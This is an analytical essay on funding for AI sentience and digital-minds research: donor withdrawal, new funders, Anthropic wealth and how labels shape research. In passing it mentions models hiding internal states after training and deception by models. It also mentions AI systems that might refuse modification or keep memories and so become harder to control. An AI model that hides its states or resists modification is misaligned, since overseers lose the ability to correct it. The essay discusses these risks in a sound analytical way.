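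Several changes since June 2024 might explain the decision. Anthropic had hired a welfare researcher, Google researchers had organised a conference on AI consciousness, and a group of funders coordinated by Longview had issued what The Digital Minds Newsletter calls the first large-scale funding call for the field. A donor joining in late 2025 would therefore not have been alone. The growth in other donors had also begun to reduce the dependence on Good Ventures that Moskovitz complained about. Or he and Tuna may have found the case more convincing as AI improved. These are guesses, because Good Ventures gave no reasons for its partial reversal, and it is unclear which of the original objections had weakened.

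The permission has had few publicly visible results so far. In its 2026 updates, Coefficient Giving advertised calls for AI safety start-ups, new global health funds, work on health in an age of powerful AI, and research on killing fish humanely. None of these calls, and none of the grants it announced, was for digital minds. However, the updates cover only a selection of its grants, and staff could have funded a project under AI safety, as they did with the Montreal grants in 2021. The fish call offered $7 million, so the organisation as a whole is evidently still willing to publicly support causes that many people find odd.

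The constraint on funding digital minds may have shifted from the donors' attention to the staff's. Berger wrote in his March letter that he did not want the organisation to lose its willingness to bet on "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics", but he also described grantmakers' time as scarce and said that helping to create new grantees took far more work per dollar than funding existing ones. Funding for technical AI safety, which already had a team, grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Digital minds had no comparable team, and Joe Carlsmith, who had written about the moral status of AI while on the staff, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. A programme officer who wanted to build the field would have had to take time from grants that were easier to make.

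Longview Philanthropy opened a public call for funding applications on digital minds in 2026. It expected grants for applied work to start at between $50,000 and $2 million each, and closed applications on 24 July.

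## What a large donor's absence does to a small field

From June 2024 until October 2025, Good Ventures would not fund work on digital minds. In a large field, researchers who lost one funder could have applied to a dozen others. But only a few dozen people worked full time on AI sentience, and few other donors paid for it, so the refusal also affected people who had never had a grant from Good Ventures.

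### Lost grants and short horizons

The research organisation Rethink Priorities lost support in several areas at once. Good Ventures' grants for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, including reports on shrimp and farmed insects. According to an account written a few months after the decision, it had also lost significant funding for digital sentience, though the author called this a "speculative estimation". The author was arguing for new donations, and so had a reason to describe the losses as serious. But an estimate is probably the best anyone could offer. Although a cancelled grant leaves a record, an organisation may never find out that a donor's staff have quietly stopped preparing a grant they would have recommended.

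Rethink Priorities raised some replacement money for digital sentience but secured no long-term commitments. Its insect work did better because The Navigation Fund, a foundation financed by Jed McCaleb, promised to sustain it through 2026. The author expected some donors to stay interested for a year or two and worried mainly about what would happen afterward.

Short grants favour quick projects and people with something to fall back on, such as tenured professors. One year is enough to test whether a current model reports its own states accurately, but training a doctoral student takes four or five years. A young philosopher deciding whether to specialise also has to guess whether the field will still have jobs in ten years.

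When a donor leaves a whole area, its grantees also lose their funding at the same time, and they all approach the same few remaining donors within a few months. One forum commenter compared the exit to a mass layoff, for which US law requires more notice because so many people in the same line of work start looking for jobs at once.

The largest losses may come from projects that would have grown. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the training programme now called MATS, giving $250,000 to what was then a side project run by some students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. MATS is one of the funder's greatest successes, so the average small grant surely achieves far less. Still, nobody could have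 known in 2019 that MATS would do so well, and a donor that skips a field's early years gives up the chance to back a similar success.

### What other donors and applicants conclude

Open Philanthropy had more research staff than almost any other funder in these areas. A smaller donor without staff might reasonably assume that Open Philanthropy had looked into digital minds and judged the work inadequate, even though Good Ventures had said that its cuts did not reflect the value of the work. Another donor might see that the field was neglected and decide to fund it. Berger's invitation to other funders encouraged the second reaction for digital minds, but his post did not mention wild animal or invertebrate welfare.

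New funders appeared within a year, but the refusal may still have scared off other donors, who would have had no reason to announce it.

The refusal also made people more cautious about what they proposed. Habryka told Moskovitz that he had spoken to several people at Open Philanthropy and was worried about the effect on them. Moskovitz replied that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", that he had not intended one, and that he would try to mitigate it. He did not work in their office and was accepting Habryka's account of how the staff felt, so his reply is not independent evidence. It still carries some weight, because a donor has little to gain by admitting this.

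Grantmakers did not have to change their minds to become more cautious. As far as Moskovitz knew, nobody had lost their job over the decision, and he thought many of the staff agreed with Habryka. But Berger had said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited bandwidth. A programme officer then has to predict how much trouble a grant will cause the donor as well as how much good it will do. Moskovitz had also chosen not to explain specific decisions, and people who don't know which grants are unacceptable tend to avoid any that might be.

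Applicants had even less information. In a later forum argument about whether Open Philanthropy avoided right-leaning groups, one user had an AI model search a spreadsheet of the funder's 2024 grants for counterexamples. Another recalled that the funder had supported a justice centre at the American Conservative Union in 2021. Whether or not the funder avoided such groups, people were trying to infer its policy from scattered evidence, and some of them probably inferred a stricter one than existed. A psychologist planning a study of chatbots could easily do the same and drop the questions about sentience before any funder saw them. An anonymous survey of what researchers had decided not to propose would be better evidence than anything Moskovitz or Habryka could supply.

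### How many projects survive

The movement was partly responsible for its dependence on a large donor. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund his projects to attract other donors and had discouraged him from working on them. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Another commenter regretted having advised people against "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate).

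An invented example shows how dependence on one donor and a delay in replacing it combine. Suppose that a field has ten projects, each costing $500,000 a year. One donor pays 60% of the total, or $3 million, by funding six projects entirely. Others fund the remaining four. The large donor leaves, and a year later new funders cover half the gap, providing $1.5 million a year. That is enough for three projects. The outcome depends on how many of the six can live on savings in the meantime:

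| Projects with a year's savings | Running during the gap year | Original projects left afterwards | New projects the money could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the six | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Two of the six | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| All six | 10 | 7 | 0 |

If the new money had arrived on time, seven of the original projects would have survived, regardless of how much they had saved. The field loses three projects because of the shortfall and can lose three more because of the delay. The new funders could start three replacements, but by then the original teams would have found other jobs.

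The top row is probably the most realistic. Ozzie Gooen pointed out in the 2024 debate that funders in this movement usually pay nonprofits only what the work costs. An organisation that gets $200,000 for a project that costs $200,000 has nothing left to save or to spend on finding other donors.

If the large donor instead pays 60% of every project's budget, each of the ten has $200,000 a year left without it. If they can get through a year on that, the new money raises each to $350,000. More projects survive this way, but all of them have to cut staff.

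This example fits invertebrate welfare better than AI sentience research, which mostly lost growth that people had expected. The year's delay, however, turned out to be about right.

### The Digital Sentience Consortium

The grantmakers Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures launched the Digital Sentience Consortium on 28 May 2025, 11 and a half months after Berger's post. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist and the Longview programme officer responsible, announced it in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025). He wrote that there was no particular reason why he should be one of the few grantmakers in the field. He had taken on the work because it was important and almost nobody else had.

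The consortium offered research fellowships, career-change fellowships, and grants for applied work, with a deadline of 9 July. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, fellows paid through a university would get a salary of $55,000 to $100,000, plus 10% of that salary as a research budget. Those paid directly would get $80,000 to $125,000 a year. The fellowships lasted one or two years, and second-year funding depended on still meeting the programme's requirements. The funders used research plans mainly to judge an applicant's interest and promise.

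The applied grants could pay for new organisations, conferences, mentoring or jobs at institutions that work on AI policy. Longview Philanthropy thought the main constraint was the small number of people in the field, and said it preferred applicants who approached the issue sensibly over advocates of a particular view.

It is hard to say how much the first round paid out, because the calls gave no total budget and Longview sends reports on its private funds to donors without publishing them. According to Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, which reproduces a Longview notice, the consortium ended with about $2.5 million of vetted projects that were ready to start but had no funding. Longview published this figure to attract donors, so it had a reason to include everything that qualified, but the figure still suggests that a shortage of money was a constraint, as well as a shortage of people.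 Longview has since held a second round, in 2026.

The new arrangement is less diverse than it looks from a list of three funders. Longview hosted the consortium and ran the applications, so applicants it rejected had few other places to try. The Navigation Fund has since transferred its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, but McCaleb founded both, so the same donor is still behind the work. Astera lists Seemay Chou as a co-founder and the president of its foundation, and says she also chairs The Navigation Fund. McCaleb's money also kept Rethink Priorities' insect research going. If he lost interest, two of the causes that Good Ventures turned away from in 2024 would struggle for funding again.

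The field has nonetheless grown, although the donor's absence may have slowed it. In mid-2026, Longview Philanthropy listed several new training programmes, including the Cambridge Digital Minds Fellowship and Neuromatch AI Sentience Scholars, and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired people to work on these questions within the past year.

### How much the field spends

The best way to estimate the field's yearly spending is from the number of people working in it. Freitas-Groff estimated that a few dozen worked in it full time in 2025. If there were 45 of them and each cost $150,000 a year, including overheads, the field spent about $7 million. That figure could easily be half or double the true one, since company researchers cost far more than $150,000 and doctoral students far less.

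Coefficient Giving gave $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, in more than 200 grants. That is about 23 times the estimate for all work on AI sentience, or between 12 and 47 times if the estimate is off by a factor of two. The gap between the two fields is larger still, because the $157 million covers only one funder and one part of AI safety. The average grant was a little under $800,000, so nine of them would have matched the estimated spending on AI sentience that year.

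The field's total funding also depends on which research is counted. Astera's neuroscience programme, which is partly about consciousness, will cost at least $60 million a year, based on the total reported in The Digital Minds Newsletter. Including all of it would make the field roughly ten times larger, but hardly any of the extra money would go to people studying AI systems.

Longview thinks research on which features go with sentience, and whether AI systems have them, should be at least ten times larger. If the whole field grew tenfold, its spending would be about $70 million a year, still less than half of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025.

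### Money from Anthropic

A much larger source of money may soon become available. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and that 80% was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' share donations with its own shares.

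Charities can't spend any of this yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Anthropic described the founders' pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and left their timing and recipients open. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and has since fallen towards $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the founders' pledges would be worth about $75 billion.

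A thousandth of the $75 billion is $75 million, more than ten years of spending on AI sentience research at the 2025 rate, though nobody has promised the field any of it. A field with a few dozen people would struggle to use that much money well. It would also come to depend on shareholders of the company whose model its researchers study most closely.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports disagreement about whether the money will be good for the nonprofits that receive it. The forum post *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* raises the concern that charities will become less honest as they compete for these donations. Its author values the unusual frankness that grantees in effective altruism can have with their funders, and thinks it could be lost. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI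 IPOs*, is also concerned about the amount of money. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so the budget for it falls if share prices fall.

An AI sentience researcher who hopes for another grant from Anthropic shareholders could be tempted to report that whether Claude is sentient remains uncertain and needs more study, since that would embarrass nobody. Good evidence that Claude suffers when users abuse it could seriously harm the company if published, while a finding that Claude feels nothing would make Anthropic's welfare programme look like a waste of money or a publicity exercise. Honest researchers often reach the same conclusion that the question is uncertain, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the hope of funding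 had influenced a report.

Several prominent figures in AI safety publicly broke with Anthropic before the share sale, which is evidence against the idea that its wealth silences people. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day the shares began trading. These critics show that speaking out is possible, but they tell us little about people who are applying for the money. A better test will be whether grantees criticize the company after next spring, when they have something to lose.

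Dependence on people with a stake in Anthropic isn't entirely new either. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit from it personally.

Hundreds of Anthropic employees giving separately would be safer for a small field than one foundation, because they wouldn't all change their minds at once. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to play an outsize role. His own cause was among those Good Ventures stopped funding. But Anthropic's employees have the same employer, depend on the same share price and in many cases move in the same social circle, so they would be less independent of one another than hundreds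 of unrelated donors.

### What happened to SETI

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) lost its main funder three decades ago because of ridicule. NASA began a ten-year radio survey in October 1992, at a planned cost of about $100 million, and Congress ended it a year later. Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada, who led the effort to end it, said he hoped this would be the end of "Martian hunting season" at the taxpayer's expense. Ending the programme saved about $12 million a year, less than a thousandth of NASA's budget.

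Private donors rescued part of NASA's programme. William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore and Paul Allen, who had all made fortunes in technology, helped the nonprofit SETI Institute continue the search of nearby stars under the name Project Phoenix. It ran from 1995 to 2004 on about $4 million to $5 million a year and examined roughly 800 stars. The other half of the programme, a survey of the whole sky, ended.

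Private money kept SETI going but did not make it secure. Allen gave more than $25 million for a new set of radio telescopes in California. The plan was for 350 dishes, but the money ran out at 42, and in April 2011 the institute had to shut the array down for several months. Members of the public gave about $200,000 to help restart it. Larger sums came years later, when the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years in 2015 and the SETI Institute announced a $200 million gift in 2023 from the estate of Franklin Antonio, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm.

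The stigma outlasted the budget cut. Jill Tarter, who led Project Phoenix, recalled that SETI became a four-letter word at NASA headquarters. The agency returned to the subject cautiously, with a workshop in 2018 and a few small grants. If research on AI sentience follows the same course, private donors will be able to sustain a small field, but officials and mainstream funders may keep avoiding the subject long after the original reason has been forgotten.

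The comparison with SETI is partly too pessimistic, because AI sentience research found new funders without anyone having to rescue an existing programme, and Good Ventures changed its position in 15 months instead of 25 years. It is also too optimistic in other ways. Project Phoenix inherited NASA's equipment and an experienced team, while AI sentience researchers had little to inherit. SETI's donors also had no financial interest in whether aliens exist, whereas Anthropic's shareholders have a financial interest in whether Claude can suffer.

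Delay also matters more for research on AI sentience than it did for SETI. The stars that NASA would have examined in 1994 were still there when Project Phoenix started the following year. AI companies replace their models every few months, and people are already forming habits and passing laws about how to treat AI. If a study of AI sentience starts two years late, researchers may first have to persuade people to change decisions they have already made.

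## How labels and budget lines shape the research that gets funded

A donor can pay for research on AI sentience without calling it that. A study of how a model behaves when users frustrate it can count as AI safety, a method for spotting pain in unfamiliar minds can count as animal welfare, and a theory of experience can count as neuroscience. AI companies can also give the work to their own staff. Each budget suits some questions better than others, so a researcher who picks a label to avoid controversy may end up doing a different study.

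### What health researchers did after a political attack

Some of the best evidence about relabelling comes from medicine. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Four of the grants funded studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October, a congressional aide meant to send NIH a list of ten grants but mistakenly sent one of more than 250, mostly on sex, drug use and HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the longer list. Republicans apologised and asked NIH to ignore that list, but NIH reviewed the grants anyway, defended them all and cancelled none.

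Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, asked the researchers how they had reacted. Kempner, a sociologist, interviewed 30 of them and used their answers to design a survey for all 162 whose grants had come under attack. The 82 who replied reported these changes:

| Change | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of later applications | 51% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
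| Reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |
| Changed job, country or career | 5% (four people) |

The deleted words included "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most researchers considered such edits cosmetic, and NIH's own staff often recommended them. But one researcher said the staff's advice could amount to "doing a different project". Another switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying married heterosexual couples.

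Kempner acknowledged that the survey can't show that the controversy caused these changes. Respondents were recalling decisions from up to three years earlier, and about half the researchers didn't reply. The true share who removed words could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the nonrespondents did, to 75%, if all of them did. Searching NIH's grant database couldn't settle the matter, because researchers had deleted the words anyone would search for.

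Fear of controversy extends beyond research on sex. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey of US faculty in which 4% to 11% had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. But everyone Kempner surveyed had a grant that members of Congress had questioned or that appeared on the lobbying group's list. Few people who study AI sentience have had a similar experience, so 51% is probably too high for them.

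In other ways, AI sentience researchers have more reason to be careful. NIH stood by its researchers, whereas Good Ventures refused to fund the subject. All but eight of Kempner's respondents had applied to NIH again, and her interviewees said this was because only federal grants could pay for large studies. A philosopher or computer scientist interested in AI sentience can choose among several budgets for a renamed project. Kempner's percentages don't transfer to this field, but researchers who reword their proposals could also end up changing what they study.

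### An AI risk budget

A funder with an AI risk budget looks for grants that will make a catastrophe less likely. Coefficient Giving limited its AI governance call, which closed in January 2026, to projects that help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year. A lawyer who wanted to study property rights for AI systems might qualify by arguing, as Salib and Goldstein do, that such rights would help prevent conflict between humans and AI, but arguing only that the systems deserve the rights would not be enough.

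Jhaveri and colleagues show how to frame sentience research in terms of safety. They call the welfare-like states they study "functional welfare", describe it as "a safety variable", and propose three tests for deciding when researchers may attribute such a state to a model. A safety team that takes this approach studies these states to protect people, so it doesn't have to choose between that goal and being kind to software.

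A safety funder has little reason to study suffering that never affects behaviour. Suppose users keep rejecting the work of two models, and one becomes erratic while the other stays polite. The funder will want to know what is wrong with the first, but if either model can suffer, the second may be suffering just as much. The funder could also count a training method as a success because it stopped the erratic behaviour, even if it had only taught the model to hide the state that caused it.

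This budget invites the charge Moskovitz feared, that worries about AI safety are really worries about machines becoming conscious. It can also draw objections from safety researchers. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* describes an argument by J Bostock, a writer on LessWrong, that granting AI systems the memory, stable values and private thoughts they might ask for would remove the tools people need to control them. The argument is about granting such requests, not studying them, and a safety funder might well want to know how dangerous each concession would be.

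### An animal welfare budget

Some work on AI is done alongside work on animals, as at New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which has a $6 million endowment. According to *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*, The Navigation Fund gave $5 million and Polaris Ventures gave $1 million. They set it up in May 2024, a month before Good Ventures announced its cuts. If the university spends 4% of the endowment a year, the centre gets $240,000, which is enough for one or two researchers and doesn't depend on a donor staying interested.

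Comparative work fits this budget well. At the Sentient Futures summit in February 2026, for example, Cameron Berg compared the signs of consciousness in leading AI models with those that researchers look for in animals. Research on systems that pursue goals but feel nothing fits less well, as does most engineering work on a model's internals.

A donor's reasons for caring about shrimp may also be reasons to doubt that AI can be conscious. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that the philosopher Ned Block thinks the views that allow for conscious AI conflict with those that allow for conscious simple animals. If consciousness depends on living tissue, a shrimp could be conscious but a chatbot couldn't, whereas if it depends on sophisticated information processing, the chatbot may be the better candidate. A donor who is unsure which view is right can reasonably fund research on both shrimp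 and AI, but one who is confident that being alive is what makes shrimp conscious has less reason to fund the AI research.

One objection is that money for AI comes at the expense of animals. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* quotes Anil Seth's warning that caring about systems that aren't conscious means "diverting attention and resources from other things that legitimately deserve them". Within a fixed animal welfare budget, any money spent on AI does reduce what is left for animals. By Karnofsky's 2016 figures, $100,000 spent on campaigns against cages would buy the equivalent of ten million years of hen life. A fellowship on AI sentience has to look very promising to compete with that, and an animal charity's supporters may feel misled if the charity funds one instead.

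### Consciousness science

Universities have studied consciousness for a long time, so a donor who funds it has less to explain. The University of Toronto's *Artificial Consciousness Initiative* was due to start this autumn with a core team of four philosophers. It will pay for a postdoctoral researcher, a speaker series and workshops, including one planned with the New York University centre on the population ethics of AI. Its research questions include AI welfare, so a donor can support that work under a name that doesn't mention welfare.

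A group like this can work on questions that take years, and nobody in it has a product to defend. But four philosophers and a postdoc can't examine the internals of a company's unreleased model, and an academic paper may come out after the model it discusses is no longer available. Critics are more likely to call such work useless than dangerous.

The Astera Institute's neuroscience programme is a much larger home for academic research, though it operates outside universities. The institute's *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program* (2025) describes a plan for Tsao's team to record activity across large numbers of neurons, work out the code the brain uses to represent objects, and then write patterns in that code back into the brain. If the theory is right, it should predict what the subject experiences. Researchers have no comparable check with a chatbot,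 because they can't assume that it experiences anything or that its reports are accurate.

Astera Institute's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* calls the question of whether AI systems can experience anything "impossible to ignore" and says that answering it requires studying brains. The institute hypothesizes that the brain produces consciousness by building stable symbols for things and combining them into a model of the world. If so, researchers could look for the same process in an AI system, though they would still have to assume that what makes brains conscious would make a computer conscious too.

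Astera describes possible benefits for medicine and AI, but doesn't discuss what people would owe a machine that turned out to be conscious. It also says its ultimate mission is to take consciousness "from evolved to engineered". This exposes Astera to accusations of recklessness that the Toronto philosophers are unlikely to face. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for instance, has called for a halt until 2050 to research that could produce conscious AI, because such systems might suffer.

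The digital sentience work that Astera took over from The Navigation Fund now has to fit the institute's own priorities. In *Sharpening Astera's focus*, McCaleb and Chou (2026) wrote that philanthropy is well suited to science involving "unpopular ideas", so they don't seem especially afraid of ridicule. But they also narrowed the institute to two areas, intelligence and AI-enabled life sciences. A project comparing brains with language models fits easily under intelligence, but a study of AI's legal status has no obvious place in either area.

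### An AI company's own staff

Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* announced the company's research programme in April 2025. Kyle Fish, who works on it, was the first full-time employee at any major AI company to focus on AI welfare, according to 80,000 Hours. The programme needs no outside donor, so Good Ventures' refusal could not stop it.

Company staff can examine a model before release and change how the company treats it, which outsiders can rarely do. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 described "answer thrashing", in which the model swings between two answers in apparent distress. Researchers linked this to internal patterns associated with panic and anxiety. The model also expressed discomfort about being a product. But these staff have less reason to study rival companies' models, or to ask what the law should require of their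 employer if a model could suffer.

Journalists were suspicious from the start. Axios' *Coming up* (2025) covered the launch under a headline about rights for "conscious" AI and said there was plenty of evidence that conscious AI is at best very far off. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) makes the marketing charge more strongly, arguing that if language models aren't conscious, training them to believe they are and using this as "a selling point" is an immense moral wrong.

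Anthropic reasonably replies that the research does not imply that current models are sentient, and it trains Claude to treat the question as open. The Decoder reports that Fish and his colleagues gave estimates ranging from 0.15% to 15% for the chance that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was conscious. Estimates that low would be odd in an advertisement, although even a small chance might intrigue some customers. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* adds that AI companies earn most of their revenue from businesses, which want fast, accurate work and have no use for software that might request breaks.

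The conflict of interest is harder to answer. In *Position*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) take no view on whether AI systems could have inner states, but argue that a company controls both the model and the test. It can train the model to express more or less distress, then choose a measure that gives the result it wants. Privacy failures harm people and may bring legal penalties, but possibly nobody will notice a faulty welfare measure. They also warn that companies could use welfare as an "accountability shield", and might excuse a defect as the model's authentic preference or refuse an outside audit on the grounds that probing would hurt the model.

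The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found signs of the first problem in a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to the summary of his post in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, he thought the model answered questions about its welfare as if Anthropic had trained it how to answer them. He suspected a series of bad decisions more than a plan, and noted that the company was investigating. Such training, even if unintended, would make the model's answers poor evidence about its welfare.

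Anthropic arranged for Eleos, an outside group, to assess one of its models in 2025, and NYU (2025) advertised a discussion that July at which Fish would present the company's evaluations and Eleos would present its own. But in *Anthropic's model welfare announcement*, Robert Long calls Fish "a friend and colleague" who helped him launch Eleos before joining Anthropic. The Eleos assessment may still be right, but a sceptic would have more reason to trust one by Xiao's group.

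Anthropic could also publish its tests and how it will interpret the results before it trains a model. That would probably not satisfy Xiao and colleagues, who point out that a person can lie on a questionnaire but can't change their stress hormones and brain scans to match, whereas training can shape every signal in a model at once. This objection is serious for any signal that the company had a reason to produce, but less convincing for answer thrashing, since no company would want its product to look panicked.

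*Anthropic*, a blog post subtitled "good methods, terrible language", argues that critics confuse the phrase "model welfare" with the real problems the company is trying to solve, such as deception by models. Anthropic could do much of this work under a safety label and attract less scorn. But the label also affects what staff record. A safety team would investigate a model that deceived its users, but might see no reason to report that a model disliked being a product.

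### What Longview asked for in 2026

Longview's 2026 call was broad enough to cover work from all of these homes. The top of its expected range for initial applied grants, $2 million, is more than a quarter of what the whole field probably spent in 2025, while the bottom, $50,000, would suit one person's small project. The 2025 call by Longview Philanthropy and its partners in the consortium had covered much of the same ground, which makes the changes in wording easy to see:

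| | 2025 applied call | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the field | Digital sentience | Digital minds |
| Preferred to advocacy | People who approach the issue "sensibly" | "Rigorous and open-minded approaches" |
| Mistakes about moral status | Not discussed | Over-attribution and under-attribution both named as risks |
| Philosophy | No special note | Purely theoretical philosophy of mind less likely to get funding |
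| Examples of governance work | Included "economic or political rights" | Rights no longer listed, outside auditors and "duties to uphold the law" added |
| Knowledge of AI risk | Ideal applicants understand the links to existential risk | The same, but "catastrophic" risk for applied grants |

Some of this looks like reputational caution, but a funder unconcerned with its reputation might have written much of it too. Longview Philanthropy warned in 2026 against both "overzealous sympathy for AI models" that blocks safety measures and denial of future evidence about what goes on inside them. Naming both mistakes helps protect a funder from the charge of anthropomorphizing, but anyone who agreed with Long and colleagues that both cause harm would name them too.

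The preference for rigour over advocacy also has two explanations. Campaigners are more likely to embarrass a funder, but a funder that doesn't know whether AI systems are sentient also has good reason not to pay people who have already decided. By the same rule, a proposal to campaign against AI rights should do no better than one to campaign for them.

Ordinary research strategy explains Longview's low interest in pure philosophy of mind better than reputational caution does, since philosophers have argued about consciousness for decades and AI companies are making decisions now. A technical paper on the metaphysics of experience is unlikely to embarrass a funder, because hardly anyone outside philosophy reads it. Longview preferred work on what makes an experience good or bad, on strategy, and on how society should respond. It also invited experiments with AI trade and ways to improve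 models' well-being, which are much easier to mock. The drawback is that many tests for AI consciousness assume that the right computation is enough for a mind, and checking that assumption requires theoretical philosophy of mind.

Caution is a more likely explanation for the missing reference to rights. The subject became more controversial between the two calls, though nothing obvious made it less important. A coalition of labour unions, faith groups and AI researchers demanded "No AI Personhood", and legislators in Missouri introduced bills to declare AI non-sentient. Longview still invited research on the legal position of AI systems. It also said it wanted more mentoring of the kind offered by several programmes, including SPAR, which had run a project on economic rights for digital minds. If caution was the reason, Longview removed the word but kept the subject, as half of Kempner's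 respondents did. But this is one phrase in a list of examples, and Longview may simply have thought of better ones.

The change from "sentience" to "minds" is even harder to interpret. The new name covers systems that might matter morally without feeling anything, which is a good intellectual reason to adopt it. It would be an odd way to avoid ridicule, because "digital minds" suggests to a hostile reader that the minds already exist. Any caution in the 2026 call can't have been a response to the attacks that September, because applications closed in July.

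Longview also has a sound reason to want applicants who understand AI risk, because some measures that might be good for a model, such as letting it keep its memories or refuse to be modified, could make it harder to control. The same requirement helps screen out people who might embarrass the safety movement. It may also favour applicants from circles close to effective altruism, where knowledge of AI risk is common, and so strengthen an association that critics use against the field. Longview's 2026 invitation to religious scholars and to researchers outside the US could counter this tendency.

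Applicants routinely adapt to such preferences. *Mapping the Landscape of Digital Sentience Research* (Adekoya, 2025) proposed a literature review in June 2025, while the first call was open. The proposal describes the project as timely because of Longview's interest in the subject, and includes plans for a memo on underfunded areas. Because everyone who applies for money shapes a project to suit the funder, Kempner reserved the term "self-censorship" for changes that researchers attributed to a controversy, and would not have applied it here.

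Researchers who would have to adapt the most may never apply. A neuroscientist who has spent ten years studying pain in fish might have a good idea for testing AI systems but no opinion about AI catastrophe. Longview said only that "ideal applicants" would understand the connection, but someone outside the field could easily read this as a requirement.

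## When a reputational cost is a good reason not to fund

A donor can avoid a subject because of how it looks without being cowardly. If a grant for research on AI sentience made officials stop listening to the same donor's AI safety grantees, it would harm people other than the donor. A donor who cares about results should count that harm just as they would count wasted money, though it is hard to estimate because no one records how much influence was lost.

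### The break-even point

Let D be the good that a grant does directly, and P the value of the donor's other work. If the grant destroys a fraction f of that other work, its net value is D − fP, so it is worth making only if

f < D/P

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant does 6 units of good and the donor's other work is worth 600. The grant does net good only if the reputational damage destroys less than 1% (6/600) of the value of that other work. For a donor whose other work is worth 20, the limit is 30% (6/20). If the damage would be 2% for either donor, the large one would lose 12 units to gain 6, while the small one would lose only 0.4. The two could agree completely about the merits of the research and the size of the stigma, and both be right to make opposite decisions.

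A limit near 1% is realistic for Good Ventures. The foundation gave roughly $800 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025, while the whole field of AI sentience research probably spent about $7 million. If a dollar did as much good in this field as in the foundation's other grants, funding the entire field would make sense only if it reduced the foundation's other impact by less than 0.9%. If a dollar did three times as much good in AI sentience research, the limit would be about 2.6%.

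Much of a donor's work doesn't depend on reputation, however, so a donor who assumes the whole portfolio is at risk will be too cautious. A vaccine protects a child equally well if newspapers mock the person who paid for it. If only 150 of the large donor's 600 units come from policy work and other projects that need goodwill, the grant could destroy up to 4% of those 150 units before it did more harm than good.

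Reputational harm is also a stronger reason against a small grant than a large one, because someone who finds the subject ridiculous will probably object to $200,000 about as strongly as to $5 million. If entering the field does the large donor 12 units of reputational harm however much it spends, a programme worth 6 units leaves it 6 worse off, and one worth 30 leaves it 18 better off. Such a donor should fund enough work to outweigh the harm or stay out of the field.

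### Harm that follows the funder and harm that doesn't

The large donor's low limit on reputational risk is a good reason for another funder to take on the work. A small foundation can take a risk that Good Ventures can't, and the research still gets done. But changing the funder helps only if the harm depends on who is paying. It wouldn't help if funding the research led officials to decide that everyone who worries about AI is eccentric, rather than just the donor.

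Suppose that a movement's work is worth 1,000 units in all, of which the large donor supports 600 and a small donor 20. The grant is again worth 6. It destroys 2% of its funder's other work and 0.3% of the whole movement's. A careless funder, who might pick a grantee with a taste for publicity, doubles the harm to the movement:

| Who funds the grant | Direct value | Harm to the funder's own work | Harm to the whole movement | Net value |
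|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large donor | 6 | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| Careful small donor | 6 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Careless small donor | 6 | 0.4 | 6 | −0.4 |

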